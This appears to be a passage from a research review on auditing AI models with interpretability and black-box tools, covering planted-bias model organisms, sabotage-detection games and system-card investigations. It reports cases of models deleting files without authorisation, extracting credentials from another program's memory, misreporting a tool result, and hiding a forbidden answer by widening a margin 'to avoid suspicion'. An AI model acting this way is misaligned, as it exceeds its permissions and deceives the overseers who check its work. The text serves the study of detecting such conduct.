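Simple gradients and relevance patching are both input attribution methods. They need access to the model's internals but show the user only a score for each fact. They improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one. Tools that show the internals in more detail made no reliable difference. When the model was truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any other method.

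Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. For a new case $X$ with decision $Y$, let $A^*$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Then

$$0 \;\le\; A^*(D,V,W) - A^*(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor can learn from the other evidence. If the model has truthfully stated its whole rule, $I$ is zero and looking inside can't help. The left-hand side is never negative, because a perfect predictor ignores useless evidence. AuditBench's investigator wasn't a perfect predictor, so honesty steering could leave it worse off.

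The formula compares an auditor who has both the explanation and the tool with one who has only the explanation, but in the main experiment, agents with a white-box tool never saw the explanation. The table therefore shows whether a tool is better than asking the model, but not how much the tool would help an auditor who had already asked.

The agents also couldn't choose their cases. All of them got the same ten, picked at random. An auditor with black-box access would change one fact at a time, as with the paired loan applications, and could quickly find out which facts matter. Relevance patching was most useful when the agent had few decisions to study. With only three, its lead over the decisions alone was about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a misleading one, and the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. An auditor who can write her own test cases might therefore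 gain less from it.

Prior knowledge helped a simple program about as much as gradients helped the agent. The program, which Zhong and colleagues included for comparison, uses no language model and searches for short decision rules consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% on the three kinds of model. Its only input was the decisions, but its designers had built in the form of the rule, which is a kind of human guidance.

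Relevance patching was better at showing which facts a rule used than at recovering the whole rule. For models without explanations, agents with the tool scored 78 and agents without it scored 62, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed facts and false ones. For the loan model, such a tool might show that postcode matters but not which postcodes lead to a refusal.

To find out why other tools failed, the researchers analysed the scores that each tool gave to five of the facts. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for over half of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Which fact was being scored, such as the car's colour or brand, accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens showed what the model was reading about rather than what it based its decision on. A probe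 for ethnicity in the loan model would have the same weakness.

### How training the models changes the result

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice and fruit flies. The analogy is only useful if planting the behaviour leaves the rest of the model intact. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that many were damaged. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and they scored only 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's.

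Wang and colleagues used a gentler method to retrain the 80 models to follow the same rules. It teaches a model to prefer one answer to another instead of copying a given answer. The new models were much closer to the original. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at helping an agent find the rule. Pando's poor result for that tool may therefore be due as much to damage from the original training as to the tool itself. In 19 models that other researchers had trained, the logit lens also revealed more about a planted quirk when the model had kept more of its general knowledge.

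The team then built its own models, with faults much like the loan model's. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, they gave each model one of three biases in answering multiple-choice medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained only the choice of answer, and the models supplied their own reasoning. After discarding models that hadn't learned the bias well enough, they had 163.

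An auditing agent examined each model three times, and a language model scored its report from 1 to 5. The agent began with ten of the model's answers to questions where the bias could affect the response. Looking inside the model with a white-box tool used two of the agent's 15 turns, leaving fewer for other work, as it would in a real audit. The agent was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21.

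When the agent had only black-box access, it did better on models whose written reasoning revealed the bias more often. For each model, the researchers took the questions with biased answers and counted how often the reasoning explicitly used the patient's sex, age or race in the biased way. The correlation between this rate and the agent's score was 0.79. But the 163 models share only three biases, and the agent found some biases more easily than others, so some of the correlation may come from differences between the biases rather than between the models.

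The loan model would be a hard case by this standard because its one-line reasons never mention the postcode. An auditor could still detect the postcode's influence by submitting paired applications.

Wang and colleagues found that more realistic models were sometimes easier to audit and sometimes harder, so researchers can't apply one correction for realism. Among models with the racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge showed more signs of the bias, both in their reasoning and in the output of a white-box tool that translates activations into words. Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality showed fewer signs of it in that tool's output. Wang and colleagues warn that these findings are correlations, and that training models to score well on measures of realism may raise the scores without making the models realistic.

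### From agents to human auditors

Anthropic hoped that agents could stand in for people in comparisons of tools, but warned that they are imperfect substitutes. Some of their failures resemble human ones, but they also fail in less human ways, such as losing track of where they are in a long investigation. AuditBench's agent was a fairly small model working within a tight limit, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using their tools.

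The distraction, at least, clearly resembles that of the practitioners who hurried through their task when they had ready-made charts. The agent that read Petri's summaries likewise asked fewer questions of its own. A human auditor might also fix on an early hypothesis, and she can't compensate by running twenty audits in parallel, as an agent can.

The ranking of the tools is less likely to carry over to people. People would soon tire of writing hundreds of prompts, so a tool that writes them might help them even more than it helped the agent, as long as something also sorted the replies. But a programmer who saw a feature for competitive programming formats might immediately think of cheating on tests. Nobody has compared the same tools with enough people to know whether the ranking would hold.

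AuditBench could make it easier to compare tools used by human auditors. A person can't audit the same model twice, but she could audit one model for each of the benchmark's 14 behaviours. Researchers could give her different tools for different models and vary the order. She would have to avoid the published list of behaviours, and she would improve with practice, but each auditor would provide several results instead of one.

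A game from January 2026 gives some direct evidence about people and agents working together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without that training. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

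Bowman judged all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had usually described individual conversations correctly, including the incriminating ones, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Scores for bizarre behaviour were particularly useful.

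The agent did the open-ended search and ranked the results, and a person interpreted the top of the ranking. This division suits an auditor who has no suspicion, and it addresses the agent's failure to recognise good evidence. It also needed no access to the model's internals. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide, and the auditor was a single expert who already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The other two models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that if they had compared the saboteurs with a released model, the agent would have caught all three without the expert's help.

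### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Planted behaviours could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. If so, white-box tools would look better in auditing games than they are in practice. The black-box tool that did so well on models trained on documents may have had a similar advantage.

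Other features of the games make them harder than many real audits. Nobody trained the loan model to deny its bias, and the lender has records of thousands of its decisions. A game can also penalise an auditor for a correct finding. Llama had quirks before anyone planted any, and an agent that reports one of these loses, even though it could be the most valuable finding in a real audit.

Each of these differences could raise or lower a tool's uplift, and such effects can be large. With the same 14 behaviours and the same tools, AuditBench's agent averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type is closest to the models auditors will face, so they recommend testing a tool on many. A tool that fails on every type is probably weak, but one that succeeds on a single type may be detecting the training method rather than the planted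 behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no uplift from autoencoders or activation oracles on behaviours that nobody had planted.

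## Audits of behaviours that nobody planted

When a fault develops during ordinary training, auditors have no known answer to check their explanation against. Anthropic describes several investigations of such faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

### A mistake that looked like a lie

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a case that began with the model's outputs. During an automated audit of its behaviour, the model used a tool to solve a maths problem. The tool returned 492, but the model told the user that it had returned 491, which was the right answer.

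The researchers then looked inside the model and found active features related to bugs and deception, which made them suspect that it was deceiving the user on purpose. They computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graph showed that the tool's result had activated a feature for numbers ending in 92, but that a feature for numbers ending in 91, which had become active while the model was reading the question, had a stronger influence on the answer. The model had apparently worked out the answer before calling the tool, then reported its own result as the tool's.

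The deception features became active only after the model had given the number. The researchers also used a second model, trained to describe activations in prose, and its description of that moment mentioned a deceptive response. Anthropic concludes that the model hadn't set out to deceive anyone but recognised afterwards that its report was misleading.

The features first led the researchers to suspect intent, and they corrected this only because of the order of events. Someone who saw a list of active features without the timing might have concluded that the model had lied. The new explanation also predicts that the model will report whatever the tool returns if the problem is too hard for it to solve while reading. Anyone could test this with prompts alone.

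Another case shows that an early signal inside a model needn't be the root cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The prose descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian from the word "next", before the user got to vodka. The researchers found similar early signs in four more transcripts, each with a different language.

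This showed when the model began to represent the language, but not why it would reply in that language. According to Karvonen and colleagues, other researchers reported that the cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

### Features as an alarm

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes investigations that started with a tool's output. The researchers listed concepts that worried them, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and found the matching autoencoder features. They monitored these features on samples of transcripts from the model's training. The system flagged any transcript on which a feature was more active than on 99% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceitful characters. People then read the most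 worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, the model had to change some code and delete files, but a bug in the exercise had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature that the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. The solution was valid, so a check of the final answer would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral ones.

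This find was useful whatever the feature's activity meant, because it exposed a broken exercise. But the search wasn't fully open-ended, since people had chosen which concepts to monitor. The threshold also guarantees some flagged transcripts even if nothing is wrong. Anthropic presents these episodes as a few examples out of many, so they don't show how much worthless material the reviewers had to discard.

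Reading the model's outputs might have been enough to raise some of these alarms. In similar monitoring of Opus 4.6, one group of features linked to awareness of being tested was active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 training transcripts. Anthropic notes that the model had usually also written that it suspected a test, so a text search could have found most of these cases.

Outputs alone can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Anthropic reports that the breadth-first agent it used to audit Claude Opus 4 found the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a pattern in which conversations drift into spiritual themes and tend to stay there. The agent was searching for worrying behaviour of any kind, and a researcher would be unlikely to include spiritual bliss in a list of features to monitor.

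### Steering as a test of causes

Mythos Preview's developers also investigated a fault they already knew about. Early versions sometimes took destructive actions that the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting files. They collected real transcripts, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times. Then they used activation steering to see what made the destructive step more or less likely.

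They tried many candidates that they expected to matter, including patterns associated with emotions, which they had found by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters feeling different things. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

Anthropic found the direction of this effect somewhat unexpected, so the guided search taught the researchers something new even though they had chosen the candidates. In ordinary transcripts without steering, positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. Anthropic suggests that negative emotions make the model stop and ruminate, as they can in people, but this is speculation. The causal effect itself has better support than anything in the case of the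 misreported number.

Steering can also show that a feature has no simple effect. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a piece of code. It searched the system for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during this search. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model searched less and did the task by ordinary means. The model also searched less when they turned the feature up, but because it refused to go on.

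If Anthropic had only turned the feature down, it would have concluded that the feature encouraged the search, and only turning it up would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the stronger effect when the feature is strong. The people who used a slider to correct CLIP mostly turned features down, so they could have missed an effect like this.

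Looking inside the model was less useful for explaining how training had produced these faults. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and the researchers had trouble tying changes in behaviour to particular features. In some cases, they found the responsible training examples by searching the data for phrases or commands from the bad transcripts. This required access to the training data but no interpretability tool.

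### GPT-2 and the keys

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran several tests on a surprising feature and reported the explanation that failed. They studied GPT-2 small on the task mentioned earlier, in which a sentence ends with words such as "gave a drink to" and the model must name the recipient. A program generated 300 sentences from lists of names, places and eight objects, and GPT-2 completed 239 correctly.

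The researchers had no hypothesis about the 61 failures. They recorded how active each of an autoencoder's 24,576 features was at the end of each sentence, then tested every feature for a difference between failures and successes. The difference remained significant for 146 features after a strict correction for the number of tests. The strongest feature was 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys.

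Encryption is unrelated to who received a drink, but the feature was barely active except on sentences containing "the keys", one of the eight objects. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and on only 19 of the other 255.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi initially wrote that GPT-2 was perhaps treating door keys as encryption keys, and that this irrelevant concept was disrupting its search for the right name. The feature had a good label and a huge statistical effect. They then ran three checks on the explanation.

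The researchers removed the feature's contribution to the activations and ran the 45 sentences again. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell from 6.7% (three right answers) to 4.4% (two). This rules out the simplest explanation, that the feature alone caused the failures. Several features might still cause them together, or the damage might happen at an earlier layer than the one where the researchers intervened.

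They next checked whether the autoencoder helped to predict failures. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier trained on the raw activations scored 0.929, and one that used the 100 strongest features scored 0.927. The "cryptographic keys" feature alone scored 0.839. Based on the published counts, a rule that only checked whether the sentence contained "keys" would score 0.838, so the feature added almost no information about failure beyond the presence of that word.

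Finally, they repeated the audit, using five sets of sentences in all. GPT-2 failed on between 75% and 93% of the keys sentences every time, but the same feature came top only once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat this as a warning against basing an explanation on one feature. The warning is fair, but the instability is less dramatic than it sounds, because the ten strongest features in the original set had nearly equal effects and small changes in the sentences could easily reorder them.

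A more ordinary explanation for the failures may be that GPT-2 was finishing a common phrase instead of naming a person. In English, "the keys to" often continues with "the house" or "the car". The other seven objects, such as a drink or the flowers, are less likely to prompt this kind of completion. Reading the model's wrong answers would test the idea in minutes, without examining the model's internals.

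The open-ended search led the researchers to a real weakness that they hadn't designed the sentences to reveal, though a table of failures by object would have shown it too. The auditor with no suspicion about the loan model could likewise start with a table of refusals by each entry on the form before he looks at any features. The features would be more useful for groupings he hadn't thought to tabulate. If he follows one up, the checks are quick, as each of these took less than ten minutes on a laptop.

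### How CHIVE investigates a surprise

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which automates the whole process from finding surprising behaviour to testing explanations for it. It has produced thousands of explanations without using the models' internals.

CHIVE starts with a large collection of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and has the model under study answer each one 30 times. An investigator agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. The investigator then writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and another model uses this question to mark every answer from then on. Because the question never changes, the investigator can't redefine the behaviour later to suit its theory.

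It then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplied a random fraction by `max`, rounded down and added `min`, so `max` wasn't the upper limit despite its name. For example, `randomNum(10, 2)` could return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9.

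The investigator suspected the names and tried several edits:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two numbers do | 73% |

The names misled Gemma, and the surrounding code made little difference. An investigation this thorough costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as certainly true, because the investigator may have missed a cause. They rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

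This apparently open-ended search needed a lot of human guidance. With written instructions alone, the investigator kept flagging behaviours that were uninteresting or too similar to one another, so the researchers repeatedly reviewed its choices by hand and built up a pool of 185 examples to show it. This stage took more manual effort than any other.

Editing prompts can also expose a cause that the model's written reasoning leaves out. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

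CHIVE might not find the loan model's fault, though, because it looks for surprises in the answers to one prompt at a time. A refusal that cites a short job history wouldn't look strange on its own, and the discrimination shows up only across many applicants. Once somebody questioned a particular refusal, editing the postcode would quickly expose the cause.

### Three tools and no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave a predictor agent the original conversation, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the cases clear, they used only edits that the experiments had shown to change the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits that had little effect were still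 plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth trying.

Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. Besides activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, the researchers tested a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a model trained to describe an activation in free-form prose. The user chooses where in the text to read the activations but, unlike with an oracle, doesn't ask a question. The prose descriptions in Anthropic's system cards are of this kind. Anthropic first called its tool an activation oracle and later renamed it an activation verbalizer.

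These are the AUC scores on 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied a second model and when they varied the number of calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success.

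The tools did influence the predictors. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. So its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

The NLA's descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. When asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, Gemma recommended one that can't generate text. The NLA's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma was representing this limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that a reminder about what chatbots do wouldn't change the answer. In another case, Gemma had to supply the name of a channel on Twitch, a streaming site, and answered "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers,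 and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly decided that the default setting didn't matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the predictor read an NLA description that explicitly stated the cause in only three cases. Less explicit clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the transcript.

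Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools do better in some auditing games because a planted behaviour can show up in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt, which makes it stand out. The causes that CHIVE finds are already in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which of them matters.

In this test, someone had already proposed the cause, so the predictor was in the position of the auditor who suspects postcodes. The result is weaker evidence about whether the tools could have given her colleague the idea. Karvonen and colleagues tried to answer that question separately, using four published cases in which researchers had found the cause of a behaviour with an NLA, including the misreported tool result. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published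 cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the misreported result, it was the first guess every time.

That seriously challenges the idea that these tools are mainly good for producing hypotheses, but there were only four cases. The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. And somebody had to notice each behaviour before anyone could describe it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a tool may still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for odd signals, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

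They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well. This is evidence against the hope that a model can explain itself better than another model can, although an earlier study of a narrower task found such an advantage with the same two models.

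### What the result means for system cards

Three of the four researchers behind CHIVE work at Anthropic, and the fourth was on its fellowship programme. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards. Karvonen and colleagues say in a post that the results neither invalidate nor validate that use.

Their test needed behaviours whose causes they could check by editing a prompt, and most of these were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model might represent such behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for a tool to detect. Investigators can also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising, while the test averages over all cases.

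The claims also differ. A system card may claim that a model regarded its workaround as legitimate, which concerns the model's internal state rather than the effect of an edit. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such claims usually imply something about cause. This one is reassuring only if the model would not have used the workaround had it regarded it as illegitimate. Their results give little support for that causal inference. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

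The test also barred predictors from steering the model or changing it in any other way, because a predictor that could intervene would nearly have been running the experiment itself. So the test doesn't count against the work on destructive actions, where the researchers did intervene. It applies much more directly to the prose descriptions and feature labels that accompany many of the transcripts.

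### What a reader of the transcript would have found

Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards don't compare their findings with those of someone who read only the transcript. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of a conclusion came from the tool.

In one episode, Mythos Preview had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active at that point. But the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading the transcript would have reached the same conclusion without the features.

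The features might have added more at an earlier moment. None of the worrying ones were active when the model wrote the broad search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. That inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often those features are active when a model deliberately breaks such a rule. We can't estimate that rate from one case or from a collection of cases chosen because they were interesting.

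A comparison wouldn't be hard to arrange. Some auditors could get only the transcripts and others the transcripts and the tool's output, with the same number of hours each. The transcripts should include episodes where nothing was wrong, to count false alarms. A few auditors could also get the tool's output from a different transcript, much as Kaur and colleagues gave people charts with the labels rearranged. If they found the wrong output equally convincing, the output's plausibility would be very weak evidence that it was right. Even without a full experiment, investigators could write down their conclusions from the transcript before they look inside the model.

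Looking inside a model is most justified when its text reveals nothing. Anthropic used its verbalizer to look for signs that Mythos Preview believed an audit was a test. It found such awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of which didn't mention it. It found the same awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary use inside the company. The contrast suggests the tool was detecting something real. But its results agreed only weakly with those of a probe built for the same purpose, and Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details.

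The scenes themselves might also explain the difference. In one, a customer asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium from an online black market, and most readers would suspect a test. A separate model could rate how artificial each scene looks from the transcript alone. If its ratings closely matched the verbalizer's, the verbalizer might be describing the scene rather than how Mythos Preview interpreted it. Researchers could use steering to follow up on the cases where the ratings differed.
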